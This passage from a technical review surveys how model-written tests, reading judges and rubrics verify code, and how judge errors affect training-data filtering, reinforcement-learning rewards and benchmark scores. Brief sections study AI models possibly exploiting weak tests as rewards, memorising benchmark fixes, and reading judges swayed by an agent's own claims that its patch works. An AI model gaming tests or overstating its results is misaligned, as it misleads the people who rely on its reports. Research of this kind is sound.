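The best model got all ten verdicts right on only 28% of tasks. That is a demanding standard, but the middle columns show that the errors aren't limited to a few unusual implementations. GLM 5.3 rejected the most invalid implementations but accepted only half of the valid alternatives, so a high rejection rate alone is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

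Two experts examined 286 failed attempts. In half of them, the tests reached the relevant behaviour but checked it wrongly or too loosely. About a third lacked the inputs needed to expose a fault, and the rest had errors that stopped the tests from running properly. One suite for a bracket parser checked only how many groups the parser returned, so it accepted a program that discarded valid groups.

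Li and colleagues had several agents each write a test suite and a fix independently. Their system runs each agent's tests on the other agents' fixes, and a reviewer checks the tests against the requirements without seeing the fixes. With three agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the share of tasks with everything right from 21.0% to 27.7%, and automatically refining the agents' instructions raised it to 32.3%. Generating three pairs and submitting one at random was hardly better than generating one, so extra fixes help mainly when the system uses them to find mistakes in the tests.

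### Meta's tests for new code changes

A change that isn't meant to fix a bug may still introduce one. To look for such bugs, a judge needs a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes these tests when an engineer submits a change. It covers only changes that another model has flagged as risky, because generating so many tests takes a lot of computation.

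A *weak catch* is a test that passes before a code change and fails after it. If the failure reveals a real bug, the test is a *strong catch*. Otherwise it is a false alarm, perhaps because the engineer intended the new behaviour or because the test is wrong.

The system generates tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the change as if it were a bug and asks a model for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. The other method tries to infer what the engineer intended:

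1. A model reads the change, its title and its summary, and describes the intention.
2. It lists mistakes that someone might make when carrying out that intention.
3. It plants each of these mistakes in a copy of the old code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copies.
5. The system runs these tests on the submitted change and keeps those that fail.

The table compares these methods with tools Meta already used to write tests for existing code. The ACH tool writes tests to catch planted faults.

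| Method | Tests generated | Weak catches | Share of tests (%) | Changes with a weak catch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests found by coincidence | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2 | |
| TestGen-LLM, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9 | |
| TestGen-LLM, need not add coverage | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Change treated as a bug | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Intention and risks inferred | 811 | 52 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

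Becker and colleagues report that the two new methods produce weak catches about four times as often as the existing tools. But they do so only about twice as often as TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement (3.8% of tests versus 2.0%).

A judge that infers the intention from the change can mistake a bug in the new code for intended behavior. Liang and colleagues similarly point out that documentation a model writes from faulty code still reflects that code, even if the test writer sees only the documentation.

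Nearly all weak catches were false alarms, so the system scores each one from −1 (probably a false alarm) to 1 (probably a real bug). One score comes from fixed rules based on patterns in the test, the change and the execution log. Signs of a false alarm include a broken test server, an incorrect stand-in for another part of the program, and a test that requires a particular number of calls to a function. A real bug is more likely if a result flips from true to false when the engineer didn't edit the expression that defines it, or if behaviour changes when the engineer only meant to reorganise the code.

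Judge models supply two more scores, based on the test, its result, the change and the inferred intention. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B classifies the failure as expected or unexpected, and the system converts the probability of that answer into a score. For the second, several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rate the chance of a real bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median.

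The engineers reviewed 600 weak catches by hand and found that discarding the ones the judge models scored lowest would cut the review work by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded catches were false alarms. The paper acknowledges that this figure is less impressive than it looks, because dismissing every catch would also have been right nearly every time. The engineers believe they discarded no real bugs.

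The three scores hardly agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.20 for any pair across all the changes. Becker and colleagues think the scores contain complementary information, and there is some support for this. When the system treated the change as a bug, all three scores indicated real bugs more often in unaccepted changes than in accepted ones. For the method that infers intention, none of these differences was statistically significant.

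After this screening, the team contacted engineers about 41 failures. The engineers confirmed eight real bugs (19.5%), four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The team described each change in behaviour and asked whether it was expected, without showing the test, so an engineer could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. This makes a success rate of one in five tolerable. But people had chosen which failures to report, so 19.5% isn't the accuracy of the automatic system. These figures also don't show how many faulty changes the system missed.

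### Tests that agents write while fixing code

Coding agents often write tests to check their own patches. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how six models did this on SWE-bench Verified. The agents could use the command line freely, and the standard prompt only briefly suggested testing edge cases.

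| Model | Issues solved (%) | Wrote test files, solved issues (%) | Wrote test files, unsolved issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 84.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 63.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 92.3 | 82.5 |

Each model wrote test files about as often for issues it failed to solve as for those it solved. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote them, yet it solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5.

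Many of these files did little testing. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value and only 8,796 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but the agent has to notice if the value is wrong.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the prompts to ask for test files or to forbid them. When asked to write them, GPT-5.2 did so for 466 issues (93.2% of the 500) where it had previously written none. It still solved 359 issues in total, because it solved 27 new ones and failed 27 that it had solved before. Gemini 3 Pro, with a similar prompt, solved 5 fewer. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek 9 fewer, and Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens.

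None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study can't rule out moderate effects. For Kimi, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could also run the project's existing tests or short commands without creating a file, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not the value of running code. It also provides little evidence about a separate judge, whose tests don't come from the author of the patch.

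The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, better models wrote fewer but more precise tests that caught the right failures.

### Tests, reading and rubrics for choosing a patch

Jain and colleagues compared running tests with reading patches as ways for a judge to choose among 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Their test-writing model generated tests for the issue, and the system ran these along with the project's existing tests. A separate 14B model read each patch and the record of the agent's work, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

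Choosing patches by tests solved 43.7% of the issues and choosing by reading solved 42.8%, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, and a perfect choice would have solved 64.4%. The combined judge keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, filters them with the existing tests, and ranks those that remain by how many generated tests they pass. The reading score breaks ties, which are common because few tests distinguish the patches. Reading plus the existing tests solved 47.4%, so the generated tests added 3.6 points.

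The reading model relied partly on the agent's remarks. When it saw only the patch, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case, it accepted an incorrect patch while giving most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried a checklist, or *rubric*, instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes the criteria, giving each a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or not, without running the code. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The table shows the share of issues solved when each method chose among 16 patches.

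| Method | Patches by Qwen3-32B (%) | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Self-written tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Reading the patch and scoring it | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

On its own, the rubric did best, and it cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for tests. A rubric can give a patch partial credit and doesn't need a test file that runs. But these tests came from one particular procedure, in which every patch scored zero if the model failed to produce the test file. Combining the tests with the rubric worked better than either alone, as in *R2E-Gym*.

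Rubrics can be too specific, just as tests can. One criterion required the patch to add a method with a particular name to a particular class, which a correct patch might not do. For patches that passed the reference tests but had low rubric scores, GPT-5 labeled 54% of the failed criteria useful, for example because they identified a missed cause or edge case. It labeled the other 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. People didn't check these labels, so they are only a rough guide.

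A judge that gives a correct patch a probability of 0.3 and an incorrect one 0.2 picks the right one but would reject both at a threshold of 0.5. *SWE-RM* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should also measure a reading judge's accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match the actual share of correct patches. Reading also has its own typical errors, such as assuming what a function does without tracing the code. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did this in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), despite instructions to trace the code.

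### Errors in the reference tests

Most of these comparisons treat a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's reference tests, which are often wrong themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

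- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, so any patch without a function of that name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that were difficult for a model. But the flawed problems in that selection alone make up about 16% of all 500 problems.

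The reference tests for the SymPy issue come from a change that fixed three separate problems with nthroot_mod, but the task describes only the missing root. A patch that does exactly what the issue asks can therefore fail those tests, and a judge that accepts the failing patch will be marked wrong.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A judge model that has memorized a fix may write tests to match it, so its results on this benchmark could overstate how well it would do on a new project.

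OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too weak rather than too strict. Human reviewers selected low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review found it in 4.1%.

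Self-written tests can help find such gaps. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers used two families of models to look for incorrect patches that had passed the reference tests of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. They confirmed the suspected errors by running counterexamples, which they then turned into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly incorrect patches without knowing the models' verdicts, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

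### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover inputs that the tests don't include. In *formal verification*, a person or a model states a property that the program should have and writes a proof that it does, and software called a proof checker verifies every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

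A proof covers every input within its stated bounds. For example, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still crash on a larger input, or return the wrong answer on an input of any size.

The judge also has to prove the right property. A proof that every x returned by nthroot_mod solves the equation wouldn't rule out a missing root. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* recommends a property that excludes anything a user would consider a bug, and reports that formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Stating such a property takes the same understanding of the specification as writing an expected output, so a judge that misreads an issue can produce a valid proof of the wrong behaviour.

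## Using the verdicts on new data: training sets, rewards and benchmark scores

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on what the developer does with the program. When a developer filters training data, a false rejection removes a good example and a false acceptance lets in a bad one. In reinforcement learning, wrong verdicts change which programs a model learns to write. On a benchmark, they raise or lower a model's score, but the developer can estimate the average error and correct for it.

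### Filtering training data

Developers often have a strong model write many solutions, then train another model on those that pass model-written tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using QwQ-32B to generate up to 16 answers to each Python problem and keeping those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

The Cohere researchers whose human study appears earlier also measured how such filtering affects the model trained on the surviving programs. For most experiments in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, they trained Cohere's Command 7B on 70,000 synthetic programs, the same 70,000 public contest-style examples each time, and a little non-code data. DeepSeek-V3 normally wrote the synthetic problems, solutions and tests. The training sets in each comparison were the same size, so the differences in results come from which programs the filter kept, not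 how many.

The table shows how each change affected the share of benchmark problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt, averaged over three training runs.

| Change | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Structured tests instead of Minimal ones | +3 |
| Contrastive tests instead of Structured ones | +1 |
| Two tests per problem instead of one | +3 |
| Three or four tests instead of two | Worse |
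| Three models writing the tests instead of one | C++ +3, Java +1, JavaScript −0.1, Python −1 |
| More hard problems instead of more easy ones | +6 |
| Passing solutions instead of failing ones, same problems | +3 |

Richer tests helped, but adding tests of the same kind stopped helping after the second, probably because each additional test removed more of the hard problems. Another Cohere model rated the difficulty of every problem, and the share of hard ones fell as the number of required passes rose.

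Some of those solutions were surely wrong, since models make more mistakes on hard problems. But models also write more wrong tests for hard problems. Suppose a test is wrong 5% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and that errors are independent. A filter with one test keeps 95% of the correct solutions to easy problems and 80% of those to hard ones. If solutions must pass four tests, the filter keeps 81% and 41%.

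Losing hard problems from a training set seems to make the trained model worse. The researchers compared a set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems with one that had the opposite mix. For both sets, they accepted any solution that passed at least 60% of its tests. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, a larger gain than any change to the filter achieved. A developer could therefore set the mix of difficulty levels in advance and filter within each level, so that the filter can't change the mix.

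Accepting programs that fail a few tests also helped. The researchers tried thresholds from 10% to 100% of tests passed, and those between 60% and 80% gave the best results in most programming languages. The effect depended on the tests, though. On LBPP, one of the harder benchmarks, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% gained about 1 point with Structured tests and also helped with Contrastive ones, but lost half a point with Minimal tests. A weak suite already accepts many incorrect programs, and a lower threshold accepts more. The differences are small for three training runs, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. The threshold also has to suit the size of the suite. With three tests, a 70% threshold still requires passing all of them, because two out of three is only 67%.

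Filtering by a judge that only read the solutions did about as well as filtering by Structured tests, but the two methods chose different programs. Only about a third of the programs selected by each judge, GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also selected by the tests, and the two judges' selections overlapped by 49%. If such different selections train similarly good models, the verdict on any one program can't matter much.

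Comparing passing and failing solutions supports the same conclusion. For about 41,000 examples, the researchers had one solution that passed most of its tests (85% on average) and another that passed almost none (5%). Training on the failing solutions instead of the passing ones lowered the score by only 3 points. This gap probably understates the value of correctness, since some of the failing solutions must have been correct programs with broken tests. The comparison also leaves out many hard problems, because it covers only those for which the teacher model could produce both kinds of solution.

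### When filtering adds nothing

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found no benefit from filtering training data with model-written tests. They started with 45,000 questions and answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a unit test for each answer that contained Python, and removed the Python answers that failed. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of the remaining examples and another on 16,000 chosen at random without filtering.

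| Training examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by model-written tests | 36.0 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Random sample | 38.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |

The filtered set did slightly worse on all three coding benchmarks. Guha and colleagues give no margins of error, so this is better evidence that the filter didn't help than that it did harm. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak test writer by current standards.

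But the result fits their other experiments, which tested many ways to filter answers in maths, science and code. None was clearly better than keeping everything, and they built their final set of 1.2 million examples without filtering the answers. This may be because the answers include long reasoning by a strong model, which can be useful to learn from even when the final program is wrong.

Larger models may benefit more from filtering. An earlier OpenThoughts dataset used answer matching and unit tests to remove wrong answers. Skipping this step raised the average coding score of a 7B model trained on the data from 21.8 to 24.2, but lowered that of a 32B model from 45.8 to 43.8.

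The two projects suggest that a developer should compare any filter's output with a random sample of the same size before relying on the filter. If the filter has a high false rejection rate, the loss of variety may outweigh the gain in correctness.

### Rewarding a model for passing weak tests

Reinforcement learning uses the tests throughout training to reward the model's own programs, rather than once to select examples. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several programs for the same task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the programs pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

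A weak test suite gives an incorrect program the same reward as a correct one. A wrong test can do more harm by giving the incorrect program a higher reward. If a model wrote candidates A, B and C from the median example and the reward required passing all three original tests, only C would earn it. Training would make programs like C more likely and correct programs like A less likely.

In the main experiment of the study whose results on judges appear earlier, Zhang tested how much harm weak test suites do. Zhang preregistered the experiment, publicly fixing the design and the criterion for success before collecting the data. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task.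 Everything else was identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

The copy of the model trained with the original tests received an average reward 8.37 points higher than the copy trained with the stricter tests, but it was no better at programming. On 292 tasks that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained with the stricter tests solved 0.20 percentage points more. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Both copies improved a little over the original model.

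Some of the extra reward was for correct programs that the stricter tests rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and found that 47.57% were wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unclear conventions or time limits.

The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of its rewarded programs failed the stricter tests at the start of training, and about the same share did at the end. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of the 11 persistent errors that Zhang checked, the typical wrong output was at least as common among falsely accepted programs from untrained models as among those from trained models. The share didn't grow for two other small models from different families either, even in new runs of 800 steps, although the experiment could easily have missed a four-point increase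 for one of them.

Before training, a check that took little compute predicted which tasks would have high rates of false rewards. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. On the 77 tasks where any did, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false acceptances. The check requires stricter tests, so a developer with new tasks would have to write them for at least a sample of those tasks.

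This is reassuring about weak test suites, but only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and short training runs. Larger models may be better at finding and exploiting gaps in the tests. Most of the tests were also correct and written by people, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards from tests with wrong expected outputs.

Some kinds of error seem to do much more damage than others. Zhang cites a study in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts caused little loss, which makes sense because random errors tend to average out. But a judge's errors are usually systematic, since the same weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to the rewards for a simple arithmetic task. Training slowed down, stalled at a lower level or collapsed, depending on the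 pattern of errors. The overall error rate didn't predict which outcome occurred, so a developer needs to know which wrong programs earn rewards as well as how many.

### Training the coder and the test writer together

Zhang's experiment relied on existing tests, and so does CURE, in which Wang and colleagues use reference tests to decide which programs are correct. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, describe a way to do without them. A single model learns to write both programs and tests, with rewards based only on how the two behave when run against each other:

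1. The model writes eight programs for a problem and eight sets of tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test and records the pass matrix.
3. A selection rule, such as counting passes, CodeT or B4, picks the programs that are probably correct.
4. Each selected program earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. The system picks one selected program at random and creates mutants of it. A test earns 1 if the selected program passes it, plus a bonus for the share of mutants that it catches. A test that can't run loses 1.

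The weight of the bonus rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model first learns to write valid tests and then demanding ones. Training steps alternate between programs and tests.

The next table shows average scores on four coding benchmarks. In the column for an untrained test writer, the model wrote new tests throughout training but only its programs earned rewards. The column without labels uses CodeT as the selection rule.

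| Model | Before training | Untrained test writer | ZeroCoder, no labels | ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems | Reference solutions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 16.6 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 32.9 | 36.3 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Using self-written tests as a reward without improving the test writer made two of the models worse and didn't help the third. Fan and colleagues suspect that the tests were too weak for the improving programs. Wrong tests may have contributed just as much. Before training, between 16% and 31% of the 7B model's tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark, and a program had to pass all the sampled tests to earn any reward.

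ZeroCoder did better for all three models, and with ten labelled problems it came close to training with full reference solutions and tests. The differences between its selection rules are less reliable. With one setting of B4, the 7B model scored 39.8 without labels but 37.1 when it also trained on the ten labelled problems. Adding labelled problems should not lower the score, so chance alone may change these scores by a few points.

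### What stops them from agreeing on errors

In ZeroCoder, the programs and tests could come to agree with each other without being correct. Several parts of the system make this less likely.

The mutants discourage trivial tests. A test that always passes would agree with any program, but it wouldn't catch any mutants and so would earn no bonus. When Fan and colleagues removed the bonus, the 7B model's coding score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above where it started. (As printed, the formula also gives the bonus to a test that every program fails. The reported mutation scores are too low for that to have counted in the evaluation, so the actual program probably excludes such tests.)

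Before training, the system also discards problems whose pass matrices contain too little information, as measured by the matrix's *rank* (the number of linearly independent rows). If every program passes every test, the rank is 1. Fan and colleagues required a rank of at least 2, which left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 training problems, depending on the model.

The selection rule can also become less accurate during training. For example, B4's priors may stop fitting as the model's programs and tests improve. Fan and colleagues use ten problems with reference solutions and tests to adjust the rule. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems, and the system keeps whichever of 80 settings of B4's priors selects correct programs most often. This takes only 2% of the training time. Adding the same ten problems to the training data for the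 other selection rules produced smaller gains, so most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the rule.

Only the labelled problems provide any information from outside the model. In the median example, for instance, the pass matrix has rank 3, so the filter would keep the problem, but CodeT would select candidate C. The wrong test, which expects 2.5 for [1,2,3,4], would earn a reward because C passes it, and a bonus for catching mutants of C that return something else. The corrected test would earn nothing for agreement because C fails it. Training would therefore reinforce the misreading in both the programs and the tests. Cai stresses in the analysis of B4 that stronger agreement inside a pass matrix isn't stronger evidence that the selected program is right.

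Ten labelled problems can show that the selection rule has generally started accepting wrong programs too readily, but they are unlikely to reveal a misreading specific to another problem. ZeroCoder's results show that shared errors weren't common enough to outweigh the useful signal for the models tested, none of which was larger than 7B. A developer who trains a larger model this way should keep some independently checked problems out of training and check whether the rewarded programs are correct.

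### Correcting a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over many programs, so a developer can correct it without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts a share p of a model's programs, with a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a, and let t be the share that is really correct. The accepted programs consist of correct ones that the judge didn't reject, t(1 − r), and incorrect ones that it accepted, (1 − t)a. Therefore

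p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − r − a)

and solving for t gives

t = (p − a)/(1 − r − a)

If the judge accepts 50% of a model's programs, with r = 0.15 and a = 0.20, the true pass rate is 0.30/0.65, or about 46%.

This formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. They also show that the uncorrected score p is too high when a model's true pass rate t is below a/(r + a) and too low when t is above it, because p − t = a − t(r + a). In the example that threshold is 57%, so the judge would make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

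The formula works only if the judge is better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. This means 1 − r − a must be greater than zero. If it is only slightly greater, the correction becomes useless, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. When it is 0.65, a one-point error in p changes the result by about 1.5 points. In Cohere's human study, on the assumptions used earlier to estimate its false rejection rate, it would be about 0.07, and the same error would change the result by about 14 points.

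### Why each model needs its own error rates

A judge can have different error rates for different models. One model might use unusual output formats that trip up the tests, while another writes neat code whose bugs appear only on rare inputs. The uncorrected scores can then rank the models in the wrong order:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate (t) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| False rejection rate (r) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
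| False acceptance rate (a) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score from the judge (p) | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Model X writes more correct programs, but Y's score is 14 points higher. Correcting both scores with the same average error rates (r = 0.125 and a = 0.20) gives X 0.47 and Y 0.68, which widens Y's lead to 20 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind in real data, though for multiple-choice questions instead of code. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, 1 − r − a was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. On maths questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation with a large difference between the models, this shared correction was less accurate than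 no correction.

Sharing error rates between models saves labelling, but Fiedler recommends first estimating 1 − r − a separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and sharing the rates only if there is no sign of a difference. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough by itself to justify sharing, because a small audit may be too imprecise to detect a real difference.

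### Auditing a sample

To estimate r and a, a developer needs an audited sample, a small set of judged programs whose correctness someone has established without relying on the judge's tests. A reasonable procedure is:

1. For each model, draw some accepted and some rejected programs at random.
2. Establish whether each is correct, using reviewers who don't see the judge's verdict.
3. Reweight the counts to match the numbers of programs that the judge accepted and rejected.
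4. Calculate r, a and the corrected score, with their uncertainty.
5. Repeat the audit when the models, the tasks or the judge change.

The reviewers can use a trusted solution, tests written by experts, or a careful reading against the specification. The reviewers' own standards also need checking. Zhang's estimate of the share of falsely rewarded programs that were really wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the rules for recognising faulty tests improved.

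Reweighting is easy to forget. Suppose the judge accepts 800 of a model's 1,000 programs and rejects 200. The reviewers check 100 from each group and find that 90 of the accepted programs and 30 of the rejected ones are correct. Applied to all 1,000 programs, these shares give:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Rejected | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The false rejection rate is 60 out of 780, or 7.7%, and the false acceptance rate is 80 out of 220, or 36.4%. The corrected score is 78%. Without reweighting, the audit would give a false rejection rate of 30 out of 120 and a false acceptance rate of 10 out of 80, and the formula would return an impossible 108%.

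The table already shows that 780 of these 1,000 programs are correct, so the developer needs the formula only when the model attempts more tasks of the same kind. If the judge accepts 70% of a new batch, the formula gives a true pass rate of about 60%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula works even when the share of correct programs changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. Harder tasks may change the error rates, for example because the judge gets more of the expected outputs wrong, and then the developer needs a new audit.

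### How uncertain the corrected score is

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in r and a as well as in p. If the audited programs are separate from the ones being scored, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁]/(1 − r − a)²

where n is the number of programs scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct programs in the audit. Lee and colleagues use this formula with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

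If the judge in the example with a corrected score of 46% had scored 1,000 programs, and the audit had contained 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the 95% margin of error would be about 9.5 points either way, more than twice the size of the correction. Scoring 10,000 programs would only reduce it to about 8.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot audit, then labelling more of whichever kind of program, correct or incorrect, contributes more to the uncertainty.

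The judge usually uses the same tests for several programs that attempt the same task, so its errors aren't independent and the formula can make the score look too precise. A *bootstrap* can deal with this by repeating the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to scientific peer review, with GPT-5.4 deciding whether pairs of review comments are similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers redrew whole papers instead of single pairs, drew new error rates to reflect the size of their audit, and recalculated the corrected score. The middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval. A bootstrap for code would redraw whole tasks.

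An audit may save less labelling than a developer hopes. In the example with 800 accepted programs, checking 100 from each group estimates the true pass rate to within about 5 points. Checking 200 programs at random, without using the judge's verdicts, gives a margin of about 5.7 points. Zhang cites a 2024 proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, whatever correction is applied.

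Comparing two models takes even more labels. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 programs from each of models X and Y, and each audit contained 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs. The corrected scores would put X ahead by 5 points, give or take about 12. That would be enough to show that Y's 14-point lead was wrong, but not that X is the better model. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require scoring and auditing about six times as many programs.
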